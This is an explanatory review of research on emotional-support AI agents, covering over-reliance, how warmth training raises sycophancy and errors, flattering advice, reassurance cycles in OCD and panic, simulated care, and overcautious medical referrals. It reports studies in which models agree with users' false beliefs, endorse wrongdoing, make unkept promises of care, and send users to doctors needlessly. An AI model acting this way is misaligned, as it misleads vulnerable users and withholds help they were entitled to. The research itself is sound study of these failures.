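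The most common signs behind the 63% figure were treating the AI as a real companion, in 58 conversations, and sharing details of one's private life, in 35. Almost anyone who uses an agent for support shares such details, so the figure is not an estimate of how many users rely on AI too much. More specific signs were rare. Five users described the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable, five indicated that they needed other people less, and one described being unable to stop. Transcripts probably miss some cases of this last kind, since people may not tell the agent that they are trying to use it less.

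The signs and harms also overlap. Emotional dependence is one of the signs, while "dependency" is one of the harms and accounts for 19 of the 117 instances of harm. The two often appeared together, partly because they describe similar things. Individual cases are more informative. One user who had asked an agent for advice about her boyfriend told it that she would hold it responsible if they broke up and the breakup went badly. She was treating the decision as partly the agent's, which is a clearer warning than how often she talked to it.

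No single sign reliably indicated harm, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend looking for signs that recur and appear together. A user who calls an agent her friend may be fine, but there is more reason for concern if she also follows its judgment over her own and has stopped seeing people.

### The case for steady use

A person with nobody else to talk to may show several of these signs and still be using an agent sensibly. Fabes and colleagues argue that we should ask what is producing an attachment rather than whether it is too strong. A user distressed when an agent becomes unavailable may be lonely or anxious, but may also be reacting to an update that changed a familiar routine overnight. Nguyen and colleagues warn that calling a pattern of use over-reliance can impose a view of how people ought to seek support, especially on those with few alternatives.

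Use of an agent should be compared with what the person would otherwise have. A widower who talks to an agent every night and sleeps better for it might otherwise lie awake alone. In the Kai trial, lonely students wrote more to the agent than others did and also gained more from it. Ash users' satisfaction with their relationships rose from 4.5 to 5.0 on a nine-point scale over four weeks. Without a control group, this does not show that Ash improved their relationships, but it gives no sign that the app was displacing them.

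Isolation also makes over-reliance more harmful. A person who confides in an agent instead of their only friend may lose the one relationship they have, a risk that someone with ten friends doesn't face. The shift in the OpenAI and MIT trial would therefore matter most for the people with the best reasons to use an agent. For them, the amount of use is a poor guide to over-reliance. Better signs are whether they still see the people they used to see and whether they would accept human help if somebody offered it.

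### Measures against over-reliance

Making an agent less relationship-seeking has the best evidence as a way to limit over-reliance. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less sad at parting from the cold versions and had less desire for AI companionship, yet they found these versions just as helpful and ended up with the same wellbeing. Their first conversations were less engaging, however. An extremely cold manner may also put people off, since 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. A designer could reasonably leave out invented feelings and life stories while keeping ordinary politeness and attention.

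Limiting memory has less support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, want regulators to cap how much an agent remembers between emotional conversations, because familiarity speeds up attachment. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues switched memory on or off at random. They found that memory made people see the AI as slightly more of a friend (by 3 points) but had little effect on most other outcomes. Even people whose model remembered nothing found warm versions more personalised than cold ones. A memory cap would also force users to repeat painful stories, and the trial mostly did not show the intended benefit.

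None of these studies compared limited with unlimited sessions. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for only 5 to 10 minutes a day and still grew sadder at parting, so a short daily limit would not by itself prevent attachment. It might still protect sleep or leave more time for other people, but a strict limit could cut people off when they have nobody else to turn to. In McAlister and colleagues' data, 19% of sessions started between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The app lets users choose a session of about 8, 15 or 30 minutes at the start, which is a gentler way to encourage them to stop.

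The evidence for referring users to other people, the most obvious measure, is thin. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' study followed an agent's advice to talk to others about her problems and said it had helped. But when the agent suggested a therapist, she replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A useful referral has to name something the person can get, such as a free service or a particular friend. An agent may also work better as part of human care than as a way of referring people to it. The 2025 review of CBT chatbots describes an NHS evaluation of one agent, Limbic Care, in which attendance was 42% higher and dropout 23% lower than with usual care. If patients could choose whether to use it, greater motivation among those who did may explain some of the difference.

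*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* also proposes that companies tell new users that regular use may reduce their preference for human support, and that agents point out when a practical conversation has turned emotional. These notices would reach people who weren't looking for support, such as someone who asks for help with an email and ends up venting about a colleague. Nobody has tested the notices, and one that appears just as someone starts to open up might feel like a rejection.

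Shi and colleagues also propose that companies stop rewarding emotional conversations for how much time users spend and how often they return. This is sensible even without a trial, because both measures rise whether people are benefiting or becoming dependent. A company could instead reward an agent when users reach a goal they had set, even if they then stop using it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an agent respond in proportion to what a user does. If someone keeps deferring to the agent, it could ask for their own view before giving its opinion. If they say that nobody else understands them, it could ask about people who have helped before. Software would have to detect these signs. Language models detected 12 of the 14 signs satisfactorily, but one in five messages in each test set contained the sign being tested.

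In real conversations the signs are much rarer. Claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable appeared 16 times in 12,726 user messages. A detector that caught 15 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other messages would raise about 127 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads the agent to ask a friendly question, but not if it locks a lonely person out of the conversation.

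## Does making an agent warmer make it less truthful?

An agent probably becomes less truthful if developers make it warm in every reply and do nothing to protect its accuracy. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the change that made a model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Lujain Ibrahim, who led the best-known experiment on this question, said in PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* that research on human communication has long suggested that warmth and directness can conflict. Kind people soften bad news or tell white lies, and language models learn from text that such people wrote.

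Warmth is not in itself sycophantic. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the reply shifts towards it, and the reply becomes less sound as a result. By this rule, "That sounds exhausting" is not sycophantic, but "You're right to cut her off" is if the agent has heard one side of a quarrel and asked nothing about the other.

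### How researchers made five models warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, sampled 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, advice and creative writing. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in the sample to be warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. As a check, they compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals.

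They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the warmer replies: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.) Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

The original and warm models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). They also answered all 125 questions in a set about conspiracy theories from the MASK benchmark. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

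Each question came in 18 forms. Some mentioned the user's mood, their relationship with the model or how much was at stake, and half of the 18 included a wrong belief. In the article's example, a user says they have been feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says sorry and agrees.

### How large the effect was

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors on all four tests: 8.6 percentage points more on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjustment for differences between tests and models, the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase varied with the kind of message.

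| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for, or deference to, the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The article's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The main text does not identify the comparisons behind this range, but the range cannot be the typical effect, because none of these averages is above 12.1. It more likely describes the worst combinations of model, test and message. The best estimates are about 7 points for a plain question and 12 points when the user is sad.

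Percentage points are easy to confuse with percentages. If a model's error rate goes from 10% to 17.4%, it rises by 7.4 percentage points, but the model makes 74% more errors. A 7.4% increase would take the rate only to 10.7%. Ibrahim and colleagues report that errors increased by an average of 60% relative to each test's starting rate, which is another way of describing the rise of about 7 percentage points.

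The article also uses 60% to describe how much wider the gap between warm and original models was when the user was sad (11.9 points against 7.4). The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compared the same 11.9 points with a baseline of 6.8 and reported that the gap nearly doubled.

### What the controls rule out

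Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to what it was meant to teach, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested general knowledge and school mathematics. The warm models did about as well as the originals, except the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect of warmth from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

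In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, which suggests that the conversations themselves did not cause the warm models' extra errors.

This control is good but imperfect. A direct style may improve accuracy and so hide some of the damage caused by training. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one to keep it stable, so the cold model may have changed less.

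Instructing the models to be warm in a system prompt, without any training, also lowered their accuracy, though the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, came when users stated a wrong belief.

### Is the training data to blame?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main problem is the training data, not the warmth. (Letian Shi, who led this October 2026 reply, is not the Shi whose team compared AI with human strangers.) A model that answers short factual questions well may get worse at them after training on long, casual chats, whatever their tone. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and later use distribution shift.

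To test for it, they also trained models on the original ChatGPT replies, without rewriting, a control that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows scores averaged across the three models on the tests most similar to those in the first study.

| Correct answers | Before training | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
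|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on warm replies lowered the models' scores by about 6 points on average, close to the drop Ibrahim and colleagues had found. But training on the original replies lowered scores just as much, so warmth caused no additional drop in this experiment.

This is a serious challenge to the first study, but it doesn't explain that study's cold control. If training on chat data were enough to make models worse, the cold models should have got worse too. The amount of training may explain the difference. Letian Shi and colleagues used ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, though they went through the data once instead of twice. This heavier training may have done enough general damage to hide a smaller effect of tone. Small models also seem easier to damage,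 since the smallest Llama was the only one to lose general knowledge in the first study.

The responses without a warm tone were also the only ones that GPT-4o had not rewritten. An older version of ChatGPT wrote them, so the models may have picked up its weaknesses. The test format matters too, because a model that only has to pick an answer cannot soften a correction until it becomes agreement. The reply used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models answer in their own words.

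### Warm prompts and the cost to honesty

Distribution shift cannot explain the effects of prompting a model to be warmer, because prompting involves no training. Letian Shi and colleagues gave two models the instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues had used for rewriting replies, which were to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and provide "sincere reassurance". Because these instructions include reassurance, which Rogers told counsellors not to give, neither study tests an accepting manner on its own.

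The reply also tested a guarded prompt that limits emotional acknowledgement to one or two sentences and forbids agreeing with incorrect claims in order to be supportive.

| Model and prompt | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 73% | 82% | 76% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, warm | 62% | 81% | 73% | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, guarded | 74% | 85% | 77% | 3.8 |
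| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 66% | 74% | 55% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm | 69% | 58% | 43% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, guarded | 67% | 80% | 61% | 3.8 |

With the warm prompt, Llama scored 16 points lower on TruthfulQA and 12 points lower on MedQA, although its score on school mathematics rose from 39% to 65%. GPT-4o-mini scored 11 points lower on TriviaQA, but part of this drop may be an artefact of the scoring, which required an exact match and could mark a chatty reply wrong for paraphrasing the correct answer. The guarded prompt avoided these losses but also removed most of the gain in empathy, as scored by GPT-4o. Neither prompt eliminated sycophancy. In a separate test on politics, philosophy and research, both models chose the answer that matched the user's stated opinion at least 77% of the time under every prompt.

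A further experiment in the reply gives evidence both for and against warmth. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers to 4,803 prompts, most of them chosen to resemble the tests. One set was warm throughout, while the tone of the other depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm with users who were mistaken, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on the uniformly warm answers lowered accuracy by an average of only about half a point on the same three factual tests. This supports the argument that suitable data prevents most of the damage.

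However, uniform warmth lowered an honesty score. The score is roughly the share of cases in which a model under pressure to say something false does not contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

| Honesty score (0 to 1) | Before training | Uniformly warm | Tone adapted to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

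Both versions used the same user prompts, so the topics in the training data can't explain why the warm models were less honest. The test had 125 questions, so Llama's 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance, but DeepSeek's 7-point gap could be. No version was trained without a tone, so it is unclear how much of Llama's fall from 0.50 to 0.27 would have happened anyway. The firm answers may also have taught the models to contradict people, in which case the two versions differed in more than tone.

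The two papers disagree about emotional users as well. Letian Shi and colleagues found that adding an emotional sentence raised honesty scores in all six model versions they tested, but they did not pair sadness with a wrong answer to a factual question, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Emotion also disrupted the original Llama, which had not been made warmer. Its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis-support resources instead of answering the question.

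### What would settle the question

Warmth and agreeableness may be separable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that made four models both warmer and safer, with a modest loss of general knowledge. In its proposed explanation, one direction in a model's internal activations corresponds to warmth and another to complying with harmful requests, with an angle θ between them. Moving the activations a distance *d* towards warmth then also moves them *d* cos θ towards compliance, which is half the distance at 60 degrees and none at 90.

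This might also explain why warmer agents often agree more with users, but the study measured compliance with harmful requests, not false statements. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth had little effect on such compliance.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to vary the tone and keep everything else the same. One model could rewrite the same conversations as a plain paraphrase, in a warm tone, in a cold tone, and in a warm tone with every correction stated outright. The plain paraphrase is the control that both papers lack. The researchers would train small and large models on each version, using both 1,617 and 15,870 conversations, and repeat each run several times. The models would then answer, in their own words, questions from users who are calm or sad, and right or wrong.

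If the data causes the errors, the plain paraphrase should reduce accuracy as much as the warm version does. If warmth causes them, the paraphrase should reduce accuracy only a little, and the warm version should reduce it most when users are sad and mistaken. If the warm version with explicit corrections stays accurate, developers could keep the warmth and change how they train for it.

Nobody has run this experiment. Current evidence suggests that heavy or unsuitable fine-tuning lowers accuracy whatever the tone, and that uniform warmth probably has a separate effect, making models more likely to agree with people who are wrong. The main evidence for this separate effect comes from results with prompts and Kirk and colleagues' steering vector, because neither method retrains the model.

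### What flattering advice does to people

Most people who confide in an agent ask about things that are harder to check than trivia, such as who was to blame for a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on such questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

One set of questions came from 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

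Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that chatbots are 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view. The research article also uses a percent sign, but the figure is almost certainly in percentage points. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, so a percentage increase over it can't be calculated. The figures for the three sets of questions were 48, 51 and 47, which average 49. For general advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%, rather than the 58% implied by a 49% relative increase.

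In one of three experiments, 800 Americans chatted with an AI about a real conflict from their lives. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a flattering model were 1.04 points surer that they had been right than those who talked to a critical one, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering model's replies higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on users' ratings can therefore reward flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

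Another of the experiments tested the effects of flattery and warmth separately. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Endorsement made people surer they were right, but style had no significant effect on how sure they were. This suggests that replacing a warm tone with a neutral one would not protect people from flattery.

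Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, and some of the people who became more certain may have been right.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questioned the choice of human baselines, such as highly rated online comments, in a letter to *Science* quoted by Simanaitis Says (2026). *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers' response, accepts that any single baseline is imperfect because people use AI in several roles that call for different amounts of agreement. A supportive listener should perhaps validate more than an adviser, but this does not justify telling someone they behaved well when they did not.

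### Comfort in place of help

An agent can avoid saying anything false and still fail the user. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) call one such failure goal displacement. In their example, a frightened person who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply tells them to take time to process the news and reach out to friends, but omits or buries practical steps such as applying for unemployment benefit that day. To detect displacement, raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and judge whether what remains answers the question.

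Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored the first replies of 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, the user faced an obstacle that a good answer had to mention. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no displaced replies to these, compared with 17% for GPT-4o and 38% for Llama 3 8B. The problem is therefore largely absent from the best recent models, at least by default. The tests used no system prompt, so the results do not cover agents told to be warm or given an empathic persona.

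Models also made the opposite mistake of offering solutions nobody had asked for. In 35 scenarios where people only wanted to be heard, Mistral 7B did this in 42% of its replies, and the group of strongest models did so in 8%. The people Raimi's team interviewed complained of this kind of rush to a conclusion.

Displacement and sycophancy are different problems. Two people rated 80 replies for both and found that 28 were sycophantic, six were displaced, and only three were both. A model can, for example, praise a bad plan and still explain how to carry it out. Training an agent to flatter less may therefore not make it more useful.

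### A warm reply that corrects the user

Suppose a user writes, "I'm so low. I've been on antidepressants for five days and feel no different. They obviously don't work on me, so I'm stopping tonight." It is understandable that the user feels low, but they are wrong to conclude that the drugs don't work on them, because antidepressants usually take weeks to work.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
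| Warm but sycophantic | "I'm so sorry. You know your own body best, and it takes courage to trust yourself." |
| Correct but cold | "That is incorrect. Antidepressants take weeks to work. Do not stop without medical advice." |
| Warm and correct | "Five days is a long time to wait when you feel this low. It's too early to tell whether they work for you, though, because they usually take a few weeks. Please don't stop tonight without talking to your doctor or a pharmacist. Have you felt worse since you started, or had any thoughts of harming yourself?" |

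The last reply acknowledges the feeling in one sentence and contradicts the belief in the next. If a rater deleted the first sentence, the user would still have a complete answer, so the reply passes Ariel and Laban's test. It also doesn't promise that the tablets will work, which the agent cannot know.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies written by skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

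## When does reassurance from a machine do harm?

An agent that corrects a user's mistakes kindly can still do harm by comforting them. Suppose a man with a racing heart asks an agent at two in the morning whether he is dying. A soothing reply could fail him in three ways, and improving the agent's medical knowledge would not help with two of them.

| Failure | Example | Would better medical knowledge fix it? |
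|---|---|---|
| The reassurance is false about the world. | "It's only panic. Your heart is fine." | Partly. The agent would make fewer mistakes, but it still couldn't examine him. |
| The reassurance is false about the speaker. | "I care about you, and I'll always be here." | No. These are not medical claims. |
| The reassurance is true but keeps an anxiety disorder going. | "Your heart tests were clear last week, so this is very unlikely to be your heart", for the fifteenth time that night. | No. The facts are already right. |

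Training a model to be warm can add factual errors, but a reply about a symptom can be unfounded even when the model's medical information is accurate. A man who reports a racing heart might be 25 with a long history of panic attacks, or 60 with heart disease, and the agent can't tell which without asking. It would be better for the agent to tell him that panic often makes the heart race, that a chat can't rule out other causes, and which symptoms mean he should call an ambulance.

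### The reassurance cycle

Reassurance that is true and well founded does most harm in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and related anxiety problems. People with OCD have obsessions, which are unwanted thoughts, urges or images, and compulsions, which are things they do to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, describes how it keeps itself going. In the case of a woman who fears she has caught HIV from a door handle, the steps would be:

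1. **Doubt.** She touches the handle and thinks, "What if there was blood on it?"
2. **Question.** She asks an agent whether people can catch HIV this way.
3. **Relief.** The agent correctly tells her that they can't, and her fear drops within seconds.
4. **Return.** The certainty fades. Perhaps she described the handle badly, or had a cut on her finger.
5. **Stronger urge.** Asking worked last time, so she asks again, sooner, and wants a more definite answer.

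The relief of being reassured rewards an anxious user for asking, which makes her more likely to ask again. When nothing bad happens, she credits the answer, so she never learns that she would have been safe without it or that the fear would have passed by itself. More facts don't help much, because she already has them. The small uncertainty that remains troubles her, and no answer can remove all of it.

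Most reassurance does not work like this. The psychologist Karr (2026), in *Digital reassurance seeking in OCD*, points out that everyone needs some reassurance, and that it can calm people and help them move on. For example, someone might ask once about a door handle, learn the answer and forget about it.

### Why therapists limit reassurance and agents don't

The main psychological treatment for OCD is exposure and response prevention. The woman would touch the handle on purpose and then not wash, check or ask anyone about it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains the current theory of why this helps. The exposure builds a new association that competes with her old one between handles and danger, but doesn't erase it. She learns most from the difference between what she predicted and what happened, if she stays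 uncertain long enough to notice it. If she asks an agent after five minutes, she ends the uncertainty early and learns only that the agent said she was safe.

Therapists therefore limit reassurance during treatment and teach relatives to do the same. Outside treatment, other people impose limits without meaning to. A sister may answer twice, hesitate the third time and then say she has had enough. According to Zaboski and colleagues, the strength of these limits depends on how fast an answer arrives, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how much effort it takes to get, and how often the person can get it. An agent can answer immediately, fluently and about the exact handle, at any hour and as many times as she asks. If the answer doesn't feel right, she can have it rephrased until it does.

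Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that a person who behaved like this would do the same harm. They also warn that never answering is no better, because some questions deserve an answer.

An accepting persona may make the harm worse. Karr cites research in which people tended to seek reassurance from others when they wanted emotional support, and online when they felt ashamed or feared judgment. Many obsessions cause shame, such as a fear of being a danger to children. An agent that promises not to judge could therefore attract questions that people would be embarrassed to ask a friend repeatedly.

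General-purpose models tend to give this kind of reassurance. Wang gave four of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, messages based on real Reddit posts by people seeking reassurance. Replies likely to reinforce the cycle were common in all four. The two open-weight models more often gave immediate, very certain answers. GPT-5.4 and Claude set more boundaries, but often kept reasoning about the worry with the user, which can also prolong it. But a broader test by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, found the least concerning chatbot behaviour when simulated users sought reassurance.

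Whether any of this makes people's conditions worse is less certain. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs Stanford's OCD clinic, told CrisisTalk that chatbots may be reinforcing some patients' anxiety and causing new symptoms in others. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Golden and Aboujaoude propose that repeated conversations with chatbots reinforce avoidance. But Zaboski and colleagues state that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that exposure therapy depends on. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* reports no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria, the spiral in which searching for health information makes people more anxious. The argument for harm relies mainly on what psychologists know about reassurance from relatives, which is often associated with worse symptoms and a poorer response to treatment.

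Agents built for therapy have rarely used exposure therapy. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found it in only one of the studies it pooled, and suggests that this may partly explain why the chatbots did so little for anxiety.

### What people with OCD write about chatbots

Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for OCD. Thirty-five described obsessions about AI, such as a fear of being falsely accused of cheating with it, and 31 described compulsions that involved using it. Some posts fell into more than one group. The remaining themes included warnings to others.

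People compulsively sought reassurance from chatbots, confessed things to them to hear that they had done nothing wrong, or had them make decisions, in one case about what to study. Many recognized that this was a compulsion and asked the forum how to stop. One person found Google less tempting because it didn't go into the specifics of a worry as ChatGPT did. For another, the AI answers that appear automatically above search results kept setting off new obsessions.

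Some posts describe people asking chatbots the questions they used to ask other people. One person had started sending their obsessive thoughts to ChatGPT and thought their friends mistook the change for improvement. This is worrying because friends who no longer hear the questions can't notice that the problem is growing. The change may also be a relief for the friends, and several people said they used chatbots to spare others.

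The 31 posts can't show how common these compulsions are, because Barkhuff searched for "AI" and "ChatGPT" and took the posts that Reddit ranked as most relevant. People who ask a chatbot once and move on also have little reason to write about it on an OCD forum. Barkhuff, who also has OCD, was the only person to classify the posts, and the diagnoses were the posters' own. (The paper dates the collection to January 2025, but this must be an error because seven of the posts are from 2026.) The posts are convincing evidence that chatbots can become part of a compulsion. Barkhuff goes further and concludes that generative AI in its current form harms people with OCD, but the posts can't show that these people would have had fewer compulsions without a chatbot.

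At least one person on the forum disagreed. They wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of an OCD spiral, and they expected to be downvoted for saying so. There is no reason to doubt the relief, but relief is also part of the reassurance cycle, and "always" suggests that the spirals kept coming back. A better sign of benefit would be that the person needed to ask less often over several weeks.

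### A three-year record of panic attacks

In *Can I Trust My Body?*, Pan, Hui and Prpa (2026) followed one person, Pan himself, over a much longer time. He has panic disorder and began using ChatGPT during attacks in 2023. The study reconstructs 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms up to June 2026 from saved conversations, health records, diaries and interviews with people who knew him. He used ChatGPT in 31 of the episodes.

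In one episode, Pan felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and was afraid he might suddenly die. ChatGPT replied that this reading alone was not an emergency. He kept measuring until he could report that it was "finally" 125/79. Only then had he described enough of the checking for ChatGPT to recognise it. Responding to the word "finally", ChatGPT explained that he was using a normal number as permission to feel safe, and told him to stop. He then admitted to more than 30 measurements in half an hour.

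This happened more than once. Among the 636 replies with a clear main purpose, 114 mainly reassured Pan and 97 mainly tried to interrupt his checking. The records don't show whether he put the monitor away that night. On another occasion, ChatGPT gave him conditions under which he could stop monitoring his blood pressure in two or three days. He immediately asked whether it was stable now, and ChatGPT said it was and gave him new conditions.

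Warnings could also worsen Pan's fear. After he took a sedative his doctor had prescribed for attacks, ChatGPT listed the drug's serious side effects, and he began watching for those instead. ChatGPT also once mentioned the old practice of breathing in and out of a paper bag, which conflicts with current first-aid guidance.

Yet Pan also benefited. During an attack in which his hands and feet went numb, he feared a stroke, and ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause numbness on both sides of the body. He remembered this, and later numbness frightened him less. He does not recall numbness troubling him at all after autumn 2025. Unlike with the blood-pressure readings, the explanation still reassured him after the conversation ended, so he had less need to ask again. He also became less afraid of his medication, prepared better questions for his doctor, and felt less trapped than when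 he used search engines.

He called friends and family less during attacks but stayed in touch with them. They had helped in ways ChatGPT had not, such as changing the subject or suggesting that he take off the watch he kept checking. One said that comforting him from afar still left them anxious and sleeping badly.

A psychiatrist whom Pan consulted stressed that anyone recommending such use more widely should first consider a person's age, existing illnesses and risk of heart disease. Pan was in his twenties, had lived with panic for years and saw doctors regularly. Someone with heart disease who had learned to read a racing heart as panic could lose valuable time before seeking help.

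Full panic attacks became much rarer over the three years, but Pan also had medication, monthly counselling and supportive friends, and Pan and colleagues do not credit ChatGPT with the improvement. Pan alone selected, coded and translated the conversations, and his reports of some benefits rely on later memories. No clinician assessed each episode at the time. The study is good evidence that reassurance and checking can follow each other within one conversation and that one person can be both helped and harmed, but it doesn't show whether help or harm is more common.

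### Is simulated care a deception?

"I'll always be here" is a prediction that can prove false, because companies do close their agents, as users of Woebot discovered. "I care about you" is harder to judge. A friend who says it is reporting a feeling and also giving the listener something to count on, such as that the friend will worry if she goes quiet. Nobody has shown that an agent has the feeling, and most agents would do nothing if she never wrote again. On this argument, the comfort is deceptive because it depends on her believing something she has no grounds to believe. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* raises a similar concern about treating chatbots as substitutes for psychotherapy, because they "simulate relational presence" without engaging with the person as another person would.

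Simulated care also conflicts with Rogers's condition of genuineness, which a therapist who expresses warmth while bored does not meet. An agent with no experience has no feelings for its words to match. If it does have any experiences, its makers have still trained it to produce warm sentences regardless of them.

Defenders reply that users know they are talking to a machine and benefit anyway. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI could care about them but still confided in it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found similar views in Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. In a rough count based on word lists, about 10%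 of the discussions were positive about sycophantic behaviour and 9.5% expressed serious concerns.

One user defended ChatGPT by citing Rogers's unconditional positive regard. But Rogers ruled out both approval and reassurance, so an agent that agrees with everything and says it cares follows little of his method.

Most users know most of the time that a chatbot is a machine, but they can know this without feeling it. One user in the study by Noshin and colleagues described how loneliness leads people to accept a chatbot's "humanity" until they come to value it, and had given up personal conversations with AI for that reason. On the OCD forum, someone who thought of a chatbot as a friend started worrying about having hurt its feelings. The clinical interview that Zaboski and colleagues are developing therefore looks at what people do. Saying "please" to a chatbot doesn't count as believing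 that it has a mind, but apologising to repair harm or holding something back to spare its feelings does.

Evidence that users benefit from empathic agents doesn't show that they benefit from the agents' false claims to care. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer models that expressed feelings did not improve wellbeing more than colder ones. People may be helped by attentive questions, the chance to put something into words or being able to talk late at night, none of which requires the agent to claim that it cares.

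Whether reassurance does harm depends largely on what the user does with it. Someone who smiles at "I'm glad you wrote" and expects nothing from it is hardly deceived. But someone who tells nobody else that she is suicidal, because the agent has promised to be there, is relying on a promise it can't keep. An honest agent could tell her, "You can write to me at any hour, but I won't notice if you don't. Who would?" This is less comforting, but it might lead her to a person who would check on her.

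### Too much caution

An agent that avoids false comfort by sending everyone to a doctor can also worsen anxiety. In *Position*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 21 low-risk health questions in August 2025. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, based the questions on their own real or imagined worries.

| Share of replies that | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
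| Recommended an unnecessary medical visit | 52% | 19% | 0% |
| Acknowledged that the risk was low | 62% | 95% | 100% |
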